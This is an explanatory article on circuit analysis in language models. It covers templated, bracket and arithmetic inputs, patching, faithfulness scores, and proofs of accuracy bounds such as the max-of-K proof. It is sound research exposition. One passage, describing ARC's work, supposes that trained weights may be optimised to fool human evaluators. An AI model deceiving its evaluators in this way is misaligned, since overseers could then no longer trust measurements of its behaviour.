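# Templated, formal-language and arithmetic inputs in circuit analyses of language models

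## What are constructed inputs, and what is a circuit analysis?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. For language models, much of this work is circuit analysis, in which researchers pick one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that produces it. They usually do this on constructed inputs, which they generate from a rule they wrote, such as a sentence template, a grammar or a random draw of numbers. Natural text is text written for a purpose other than the experiment, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles or code. Language models are mostly used on natural text, so it matters whether a conclusion reached on one kind of input also holds on another, which is called transfer.

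### From text to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. The split varies between models and can break one word into several tokens. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1 (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). People who build inputs for experiments tend to choose names and numbers that fit into a single token, because a one-token answer is much easier to score.

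The prediction consists of a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. At each position the model carries a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, and the components in each layer add to it. An attention head moves information to the current position from earlier ones, giving some positions more weight than others (researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with high weight). An MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole thing as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step,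 it is:

final residual stream = initial token vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads contribute to that sum. Because their contributions are added together, it is natural to remove one head and see what changes. However, later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing one head can change many other terms.

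### Four kinds of constructed input

The best-known constructed input is the indirect-object sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used unfinished sentences about one person giving something to another. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They wrote 15 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots, and filled the slots at random from lists of names, places and objects. The templates, the lists and the rule for drawing from them define an input distribution, which is the set of possible inputs and the probability of each.

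Bracket strings come from a formal grammar. A Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced strings over some types of bracket, so it includes "[()]" but not "([)]". In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) defined a distribution over such strings by making the next bracket an opening one with a fixed probability, except where the grammar or a cap on nesting depth leaves no choice. The strings have no meaning, but they contain nesting and long-range dependencies like those in the syntax of natural and programming languages.

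A typical arithmetic input is "10 + 50 =", for which the right next token is "60". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts of exactly four tokens (a number, an operator, a number, an equals sign). It keeps operands and results within the range that each model encodes as single tokens, which is 0 to 1,000 for Llama3-8B.

The simplest case is a list of four integers from 0 to 63, such as 12, 47, 3, 30, from which the model must output the largest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), every list is equally likely. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to check every one.

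In each of these cases, the rule that generates the input also gives the right answer, and the researcher can change one feature while holding the rest fixed. Natural text rarely allows either. But constructed inputs are less rich than natural text. According to *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026), many synthetic datasets are flat or sequential and lack the recursive structure central to language.

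A circuit analysis can also cover less than the name of its task suggests. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer, and a measure of success. "Addition" is a human concept, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, stress that a dataset only stands in for it. Nikankin and colleagues discarded every prompt that the model answered wrongly, to keep noise out of the circuit. That is a sensible choice, but their evidence about how models do arithmetic covers only short prompts with small numbers that the model already gets right.

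### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model can be drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects contains 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads.

Researchers test whether a component belongs in a circuit by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing how the prediction changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components rely on the removed component's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the reference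 set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of reference set matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names in them. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the model needs to find the answer.

A more targeted method takes the replacement from one other input. Usually the two inputs form a minimal pair, differing only in the feature under study: the sentence above, for instance, and the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure:

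1. Run the model on one sentence and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the other sentence, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value.
3. See how far the prediction has moved from one name towards the other.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

What patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. If "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is paired with the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", the answer changes from Mary to John and also moves from the first name in the sentence to the second. If it is paired with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer still changes from Mary to John but stays in first place. A head that carries only the position of the answer would then produce the same output in both runs, so patching it would show no effect, however heavily the model relies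 on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which each pair of prompts used a single variable name throughout, so patching within pairs missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation gave a more complete circuit.

Patching component outputs from the wrong-answer run into the right-answer run shows which components the behaviour needs, and patching in the other direction shows which ones are enough to restore it. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who only removes components will conclude that neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results support claims about the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

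### Logit difference and faithfulness

The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. For the indirect-object sentence, that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a name being likely at this point in the sentence. *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the same two tokens' logits in the same order for both prompts in a minimal pair, so a working circuit gives a positive difference on one prompt and a negative one on the other.

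Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| What runs normally | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full model | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Only the circuit | 14.3 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Nothing (all components ablated) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, use the normalised formula

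faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference, in practice averaged over many prompts. The example gives (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Scores can fall outside that range. A circuit that leaves out components which push against the right answer can beat the full model, and one automatically extracted circuit in Zhang and colleagues' tests scored 1.167.

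Faithfulness figures from different papers are often not comparable. Wang and colleagues left out the baseline term and reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, because it fell short of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit scores 0.96, but their metric compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, not with that of a specified wrong answer. The ablation method can also change the score substantially, even when the formula stays the same. Zhang and colleagues rescored the 26-head indirect-object circuit and got 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 when the replacement outputs came from individual sentences with three different names.

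The same circuit scored 0.956 on average but reproduced only 15.2% of the cases in which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. The model makes few such errors, so they barely affect the average, but the circuit would do little to explain them.

### Task-trained and pretrained models

A task-trained model, usually a small one, learns only from constructed inputs. Gross and colleagues' model for finding the largest number is an extreme case, with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and a vocabulary of 64 integers. A pretrained model has learned from large amounts of natural text, and researchers use constructed inputs only to test it. The same type of input can be used with both kinds of model. For example, Wen and colleagues trained transformers only on brackets, while *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested existing language models on bracket prompts.

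A researcher who trains a model on a task can keep training until the model does it well, and Gross and colleagues' 151 models averaged 99.92% accuracy. A researcher who studies a pretrained model has to work with the abilities it already has, and there is little point in looking for an addition circuit in a model that cannot add. On addition prompts, Mueller and colleagues measured 96% accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, 65% for Gemma-2 2B, 37% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 0% for GPT-2 small.

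"Transfer to real text" means something different in the two cases. The number-list model can't process a newspaper article, because its vocabulary contains no words. A lesson about how networks solve this kind of problem might transfer, but testing that requires analysing the inside of a second model that was trained on text. The two models will differ in weights, size and training data, so if the lesson fails, any of these differences could be the reason. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, small models show "grokking", a sudden jump from memorising to generalising. Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has yet shown that results about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

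For a pretrained model, the weights stay the same and only the inputs change. Researchers can therefore run GPT-2 small on a web page and directly test the narrower question of whether the heads that copied names in the templates still copy names there.

### Components, algorithm and performance

Some conclusions name the components that matter, such as a list of heads. To test these conclusions within one model, Rai and colleagues measure how faithful the old circuit is on new inputs. They also find a new circuit on those inputs and count the edges that the two circuits share. The tests can disagree, because the old circuit may stay faithful while sharing only some of its edges with the new one.

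A list of heads from one model doesn't obviously carry over to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the same head to perform the same function even in two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Trott suggests comparing heads in other ways, including by what they do, how deep in the model they sit and when in training they appear. Trott ran natural stories through nine training runs at each of four sizes of the Pythia model family, looking for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network was much less consistent.

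Other conclusions describe an algorithm, the steps of the computation, and leave open which components carry them out. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the circuit for this task through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm tended to stay the same. Equal performance is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Wen and colleagues' bracket models could all reach at least 97% accuracy and still differ widely in where their heads attended.

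A model's performance is specific to an input distribution. Sometimes it is measured, as when GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 template sentences. Gross and colleagues instead proved accuracy bounds, which are lower limits on a model's accuracy over a stated input distribution. A proof removes sampling error, but the bound still applies only to that distribution. A model with a proved accuracy of 95% over all 16.8 million number lists could still be wrong on every list in a distribution drawn only from the other 5%.

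## Why does a proof about a model need a specified input distribution, and how far does its guarantee reach?

Gross and colleagues write every guarantee about a model's performance in the same form:

E[f(l, M(x))] ≥ b, for (l, x) drawn from D

Here M is the model, x is an input and l is its right answer. D is a probability distribution over input-answer pairs, f scores the model's output against the answer, and b is the lower bound that the proof establishes. In words, the model's average score on inputs from D is at least b. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is the accuracy and b is an accuracy bound. Other scores fit the same form. Gross and colleagues say that it takes only a little more work to bound log-loss, the usual training loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability.

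The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true average score, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of running that calculation on the actual model. A calculation that always returns 0 satisfies the argument but gives a useless bound. Running the model on every input in D gives the exact average but takes the most computation.

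A guarantee about a model's accuracy means nothing without a specified input distribution. A model that gets even one input wrong has accuracy 0 under the distribution that always produces that input, so only a perfect model has an accuracy guarantee that holds under every distribution. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves a similar limit for algorithms that learn to generate text from examples. Every such algorithm fails almost all the time on some distribution, and the paper gets positive results only by assuming that the distribution is well behaved.

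A guarantee needs no input probabilities if it covers every input in some set. Most earlier work on verifying neural networks proves such guarantees for small regions around single inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the idea to internal mechanisms. It starts from an observation about one input, such as where a head attends, and certifies that the observation holds throughout a bounded region around that input. The region is defined by limited changes to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. In principle, the central input could be a sentence from a newspaper, and its probability would not matter. But replacing one word can move the input out of the region, so the certificate may not cover even the next sentence in the same article.

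### What the distribution has to supply

To state a bound on average performance, a researcher needs to know which inputs are possible, how probable each one is, and the right answer to each. With constructed inputs, the researcher knows all three.

| | Lists of four numbers | Indirect-object templates | Natural text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible inputs | All 64⁴ lists | Every way of filling the slots | No known rule separates text that people might write from text that they wouldn't |
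| Probabilities | Equal | Fixed by the rule for filling the slots | Unknown, though samples give estimates |
| Right answer | The largest number | The name that occurs once | The token that the author wrote, or a human judgement |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate how models behave by reasoning from their weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the distribution of most interest as something like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", which researchers know only through examples. It also points out that researchers have to count how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, because they can't work out those frequencies by reasoning alone.

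Right answers are also hard to define for natural text. The token the writer chose next can serve as the label, but other tokens would often have been just as good. After "John gave a drink to", a writer could have put "the" or "his". Even on the template sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the intended name an average probability of only 49%. Their 99.3% success rate is based on comparing only the two names in the sentence, which is reasonable because the template guarantees that one of them is right.

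One way to turn natural text into a fully specified distribution is to take a fixed collection of documents and give each equal weight. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that running a network on every item in a dataset and recording the results proves its loss on that dataset. This is a theorem about natural text, but it covers only the text in the collection, and people mostly want to know about text they haven't collected.

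Specifying D doesn't make a proof easy either. The same paper tries to replace the item-by-item check with a shorter proof for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that learns to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the previous layer's error bound by a constant (the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs) and adds new error. If the constant were 2, an early error could grow 4,096-fold over 12 layers. The proof has to allow for this worst case even if the actual error is tiny.

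### Which distributions can a computer check completely?

The templates are small enough to check completely. According to their appendix, Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and chose the place and the object from "a hand-made list of 20 common words". The wording leaves it unclear whether there were 20 places and 20 objects or 20 words in total. With 20 of each, one template has

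100 × 99 × 20 × 20 = 3,960,000

fillings, since the two names must differ. Thirteen of the 15 templates contain both a place and an object, while the other two contain only names. Each template also comes in two versions, depending on which name comes first. That makes about 103 million prompts in total, or about 26 million if the list held ten places and ten objects.

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Running all 103 million prompts, at about 15 tokens each, would therefore take around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a few hours on one modern GPU. The full run would replace Wang and colleagues' sampled estimate with an exact figure and so prove a bound for this distribution.

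Free text has too many possible inputs to check one by one. The sentence about Mary and John is 15 tokens long with the final name filled in. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, strings of that length. A computer that checked a trillion strings per second would need about 10⁵¹ years to check them all. Most of these strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but there is no rule for recognising gibberish that would let a researcher skip it.

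A proof can sometimes cover a huge number of inputs. There are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 63, and Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds over all of them by using what they knew about the models' weights. They note that even some infinite input sets allow an exact calculation, provided that the distribution is computable and the set is compact, a technical condition. So the size of natural text might be manageable if someone found enough structure in the model. The missing formula for D would still be a problem, because a proof of any length needs it.

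### Carrying a guarantee to another distribution

Suppose that a proof covers the distribution P, but the model will be used on a different distribution, Q. Write e(x) = 1 if the model gets input x wrong and e(x) = 0 if it gets it right. Suppose also that no input is more than c times as probable under Q as under P, so Q(x) ≤ c · P(x) for every x. Then

error under Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ c · Σ P(x) e(x) = c × error under P

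If the error under P is proved to be at most 5%, then the error under Q is at most 10% for c = 2 and at most 50% for c = 10. At c = 20 the limit is 100%, so the proof guarantees nothing about Q. No better general rule is possible, since Q could be spread evenly over the 5% of lists that the model gets wrong.

Some changes of distribution are harmless. The templates use all 100 names equally often, but some names are more common in real text. Suppose the most common names are three times as frequent in real text as in the templates, and nothing else differs. A sentence with two such names is about nine times as probable in real text, so c is about 9. If the true error on the templates were 0.7%, the error with realistic name frequencies would be at most 6.3%.

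c tends to grow exponentially with the length of the input. Suppose Q draws its four numbers only from 0 to 31. Each number is then twice as probable as before, so each list is 2⁴ = 16 times as probable, and a 5% error bound becomes 80%. For lists of ten numbers, c would be 1,024. In a 15-token string, a factor of only 1.5 at each position pushes c above 400.

A proof that splits the inputs into cases can do better than this. Gross and colleagues bound performance separately on different groups of inputs and then combine the results, so moving to a new distribution is partly a matter of changing the weights. Here is an example with made-up bounds:

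| Type of list | Share under P | Share under Q | Proved accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest number is 32 or more | 93.75% | 0% | 98% |
| All numbers are below 32 | 6.25% | 100% | 60% |

Under P, the overall bound guarantees 95.6% accuracy. Multiplying the remaining 4.4% error by c = 16 gives 70%, which guarantees only 30% accuracy under Q. The bound in the second row guarantees 60%. It still applies under Q because Q, like P, treats all the lists in that row as equally likely. If Q also changed the probabilities within a row, the researcher would need finer cases or a bound that held for every list in the row.

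Gross and colleagues also suggest proving a bound over a very broad distribution when the eventual one is unknown, so that the bound covers whatever inputs occur. They warn, however, that the bound may be poor for a distribution far from the uniform one used in training, because too little of the work in the proof may go to the inputs that matter most. Breadth also increases c. A uniform distribution over all 3 × 10⁷⁰ strings of 15 tokens includes every English sentence of that length, but gives each one such a small probability that c is enormous for any realistic Q.

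If Q gives positive probability to an input that P gives probability zero, no finite c satisfies the condition. This happens when Q includes a first name beyond the 100 that P uses, or a sentence that mentions the gift before the place in a way that no template allows. The model may well handle such sentences correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### How much of natural text does a template cover?

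Natural text might still contain some sentences that fit the template. Call their share of all text q, and suppose for now that within this share the probabilities match those in the proof. Then

accuracy on all text = q × (accuracy inside the template) + (1 − q) × (accuracy outside) ≥ q × b

The second term disappears because accuracy outside the template could be zero. If one prompt in a million fits the template and b is 99%, the proved accuracy over all text is 0.000099%. A 90% guarantee with the same b would require templates that cover about 91% of text.

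If several templates don't overlap, their contributions q × b add up, so a large enough collection could in principle reach a useful total. If the probabilities inside a template differ from those in the proof by a factor of up to c, b in the formula becomes 1 − c(1 − b), or zero if that is negative.

The formula also requires a score that never falls below zero. Accuracy meets this condition, but log-loss has no upper limit, so a small share of text outside the templates could in principle raise the average loss by any amount.

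Finding q requires counting how often text in a real sample fits the template, so q × b is partly a statistical estimate even if the bound b is a theorem.

### Sampling natural text instead

If the guarantee needs a sample anyway, a researcher could skip the proof, draw prompts from natural text and score the model on them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says how far the measured accuracy can be from the true one. For n independent samples and a permitted failure probability δ, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

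√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

except with probability at most δ. For 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. A model that scores 92% on the sample therefore has a true accuracy of at least 90.5%, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. For the 100,000 template sentences that Wang and colleagues ran, the margin is about half a point, so a 99.3% success rate supports a lower limit of about 98.8%.

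The inequality requires no formula for the distribution of text, and it holds regardless of the model's size or whether anyone understands the model. For average accuracy on text that researchers can sample, it is far more informative than any proof carried over from templated inputs.

It does need independent samples from the right source, though. Ten thousand positions in a handful of long documents are not ten thousand independent samples. If the sample comes from last year's web pages but the model will be answering next year's users, there are again two distributions, P and Q, and the same difficulties with c apply.

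Sampling can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate is below about 0.046% with 99% confidence, but a service that handles a billion prompts could still have up to 460,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in a million prompts has a 99% chance of not appearing in the sample. Sampling is impractical for much rarer events, so ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) looks for ways to estimate their probability from the model's structure.

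A proof is better than testing at ruling out rare failures only if its bound is very tight. An accuracy bound of 95% allows any failure that affects up to 5% of inputs, so it is weaker evidence against rare failures than the 10,000 clean tests. Running the model on every input gives a complete list of failures, including the rare ones.

Sampling and proof also give very different results from the same evidence. Suppose a model is correct on 100 number lists chosen at random from 16.8 million. Sampling theory then gives 99% confidence that its accuracy is at least 95.5%. A proof that used only those 100 checks would give a lower bound of 0.0006%, because the model could be wrong on every other list. ARC wants its estimators to treat checked inputs as a proof does, even though the estimators aren't full proofs. For example, suppose a rough calculation puts the average of a function of n bits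 at 0, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Without a further explanation, an estimator should put the average at 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would put it at 1.

ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from random samples, but it wants an analysis of the model itself that doesn't rely on sampling, even though sampling works well. Its reason is that training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while the input distribution has not been optimised in that way.

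In the simplest example, a researcher knows that the inputs follow a bell curve of known width but doesn't know its centre. The researcher estimates the centre from samples, then calculates the model's average output over the fitted curve. With T samples, the expected squared error of this method shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Running the samples through the model and averaging the outputs gives the same rate, but the error is larger by a constant factor. The gain depends on knowing the shape of the curve in advance. Natural text has no comparably simple shape, and according to the 2026 post, ARC has spent very little time working on the problem concretely.

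## How does the max-of-K proof work, and what does it assume about its inputs?

Gross and colleagues asked whether it is possible to prove something useful about a trained network with less work than running it on every input. They chose a very simple task, finding the largest of K numbers, and an input distribution they knew exactly. In the main experiment K is 4, the longest list for which they could feasibly check every case.

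The model has 8,320 parameters. Training it on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible, took less than an hour on one processor core.

### What the weights contain

The model makes its prediction at the last position in the list. The prediction depends on the attention head, which mixes information from all four numbers, and on a direct path from the last number to the output. Because the model has only one layer and no MLP, researchers can multiply its weight matrices together in advance and turn the whole model into a few lookup tables. One 64 × 64 table holds the attention score for every pairing of a last number with a number in the list. Another holds how much attending to a given number changes each of the 64 logits.

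The attention table is very close to a rank-one matrix, one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and in these models the first piece is about 620 times as large as the second. The scores in the first piece depend very little on the last number, but they rise with the number attended to, by 1.236 per unit on average. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

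The other table shows that the head copies the number it attends to. If it attends to 47, for example, the logit for 47 is higher than all the others, by about 21.7 on average. For the smallest numbers, up to about 6, another logit can be higher.

The rest of the model matters very little. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention score to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They worked this out on one model and then checked it on all 151.

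Here is how the model handles a single list. In 12, 47, 3, 30, the closest rival to 47 is 30. It is 17 lower, so its score is about 21 lower and it gets less than a billionth of the attention. The list 12, 47, 46, 30 is harder:

| Number | Score relative to 47 | Exponential | Share of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 | 0 | 1 | 77.5% |
| 46 | −1.236 | 0.291 | 22.5% |
| 30 | −21.0 | below 10⁻⁹ | about 0 |
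| 12 | −43.3 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | about 0 |

Attending only to 47 would put the logit for 47 about 21.7 above the logit for 46, and attending only to 46 would do the reverse. The mixture leaves 47 ahead by 0.775 × 21.7 − 0.225 × 21.7 ≈ 11.9, so the model answers correctly.

This calculation uses averages, but the actual entries for 46 and 47 could be far from average. A proof has to look up those entries or assume their worst-case values.

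### Checking fewer lists

The brute-force proof runs the model on every list, which takes no understanding of how the model works.

The next proof checks only what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which are lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 12, 47, 3, 30, the relevant pure sequences are 12, 47, 12, 30 and 3, 47, 3, 30. If the model is right on both, it must be right on the original list.

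The reason is a fact about fractions. Take any wrong answer and ask how far the head puts it ahead of 47. That lead is an average weighted by attention, so it has the form N/W, where W is the total weight and N is the weighted sum. Call it N₁/W₁ for the list with two 12s and N₂/W₂ for the list with two 3s. The original list has one of each, so (leaving position aside) its lead is

(N₁ + N₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

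Adding the numerators and the denominators of two fractions always gives a fraction between them, as 4/6 lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The direct path adds the same amount for the two pure lists and the mixed one, because all three end in the same number. So if no wrong answer scores higher than the correct one on either pure list, none can on the mixed list. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity, and their version of the argument also handles position.

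The proof checks every combination of the largest number, the last number, a third number and how many copies of that third number appear. For lists of four, there are 178,816 cases. The proof assumes the least favourable order in each case, and the lookup tables mean that each check takes little computation. The total computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is why this is called the "cubic" proof.

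The shortcut leaves out some correct answers. If the model failed on 46, 47, 46, 30, the proof couldn't count 12, 47, 46, 30 as correct either, even though the model gets it right. On average, the cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 99.92%.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

To use still less compute, the "sub-cubic" proofs loop over only the largest number and the last one, and treat all third numbers far enough below the largest as a single group. They assume that the third number draws as much attention as any member of the group could, and that it affects the logits as harmfully as any member could. These two worst cases may come from different numbers, so the combined case may not match any real list.

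Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, which replaces whatever the researcher hasn't explained with the values that hurt the model's performance most. This gives a lower bound on performance, whereas mean ablation only estimates how the model performs without a component.

The list 12, 47, 46, 30 shows what this costs. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest number typically puts it at least 7 ahead of every rival. Attending to another number can typically put some rival up to about 43 ahead. With the attention shares from the table, the guaranteed lead for 47 is

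0.775 × 7 − 0.225 × 43 ≈ −4.3

The result is negative, so the proof can't certify this list, even though the model gets it right by a wide margin. If the list contains 45 instead of 46, the rival's share of attention falls to 7.8% and the guaranteed lead becomes 0.922 × 7 − 0.078 × 43 ≈ 3.1, which is enough to certify the list. The proof therefore fails on lists whose second-largest number is too close to the largest, about 6.9% of all lists for this model.

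Assuming the worst separately for each part can also make the accuracy bound lower than necessary. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 or 0, depending on some number in the list, and another part contributes −10 whenever the first contributes 10, and 0 otherwise. The true total is always 0, but adding the two separate minima gives −10. Gross and colleagues' "mean+diff trick" moves the shared variation from one part to the other before taking the minima. Without this trick, the bound drops by half.

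| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic with a crude SVD bound on the direct path | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The last figure amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. Since 64 lists repeat a single number four times, this proof seems to certify little beyond those.

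All of these bounds are for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding error to future work, although they expect existing methods to handle it.

The proofs also measure how well the model is understood. The brute-force proof leaves about 2³⁰ numbers unexplained, one for each of the 64 logits on each list. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, roughly the number of entries in the lookup tables. Among the sub-cubic proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, the bound was tighter for models whose tables were closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to grade explanations, in which the tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. But the grade depends on the input distribution, because errors on very rare inputs barely lower it.

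### What the proof needs from its inputs

| Property of the inputs | Where the proof uses it |
| --- | --- |
| There are 64 possible numbers | The lookup tables and the loops over largest, last and third number |
| Every list has four numbers | The count of copies of the third number, and the model's separate learned vector for each position |
| All lists are equally likely | The last step, which divides the number of certified lists by 64⁴ |
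| The largest number is the right answer | The division into cases, and the test that each case must pass |

Equal probability is the easiest of these assumptions to drop, because reweighting the cases, as described earlier, gives a bound for another distribution over the same lists, though that bound may be much worse. The finite vocabulary matters more, because the cubic proof needs a finite set of numbers to loop over. Gross and colleagues' remark that some infinite input sets allow an exact calculation is about the brute-force method.

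A vocabulary as large as GPT-2's would not by itself make the cubic proof impractical. GPT-2's vocabulary is about 785 times as large as this model's, so the proof would need about 785³ ≈ 480 million times as many operations, or roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in total. A modern GPU can do that many in several minutes.

The proof's assumptions about the right answer are much harder to replace. The convexity argument works because the list 12, 47, 3, 30 and the two pure lists all have the same answer. The proof can also assume the worst order because order never changes which number is largest. Sentences have neither property. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replacing or moving a single name can change the right continuation. A proof for sentences would need some other way of grouping inputs that share an answer.

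The input distribution also shapes what the model learns. The head may fail to copy numbers from 0 to 6, but only about 0.014% of lists consist entirely of such numbers, so the training set would have contained about 55 of them. Under the uniform distribution this flaw barely affects accuracy, so training may not correct it and the proof can leave it out. If someone used the model only on numbers from 0 to 6, the flaw could affect every list.

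The direct path shows a similar effect, slightly favouring large numbers whatever the last number is. Gross and colleagues attribute this to the training distribution, in which the answer is usually large.

### Transfer across seeds, lengths and text

The 151 models were trained with the same procedure but different random seeds. Gross and colleagues designed their proofs around one model and then ran them on all 151. The bounds were guaranteed to be valid, but they could have been useless on models whose weights were arranged differently. The cubic bound instead varied little across models, averaging 95.3% with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

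They also trained another 604 models on longer lists. The cubic proof guaranteed an average of 94.1% for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of twenty would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. This is the best evidence in the paper that understanding a model can make a proof possible where exhaustive checking is infeasible.

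But these results only show that the proof method transfers between models with the same architecture, trained on the same task and the same kind of distribution. Even a longer list required a new model, because a model trained on four positions has no vector for a fifth position.

Gross and colleagues didn't try to apply their approach to text. They describe scaling to larger models as an open question, and list MLPs, layer normalisation (which rescales the residual stream) and more complex domains as future work.

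### Errors that multiply

Even with an exact distribution for natural text, the attention table would remain an obstacle. It is the product of four weight matrices, and multiplying them out in full takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. Those proofs instead extract the few largest rank-one components of each matrix, calculate their effect exactly, and bound the remainder, which looks like random noise.

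In the closely studied model, the combined leftover changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the true error is harmless. But a proof has to bound the error without already knowing it, and the result depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply the four leftover matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 (the true value) |
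| Multiply them, then use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
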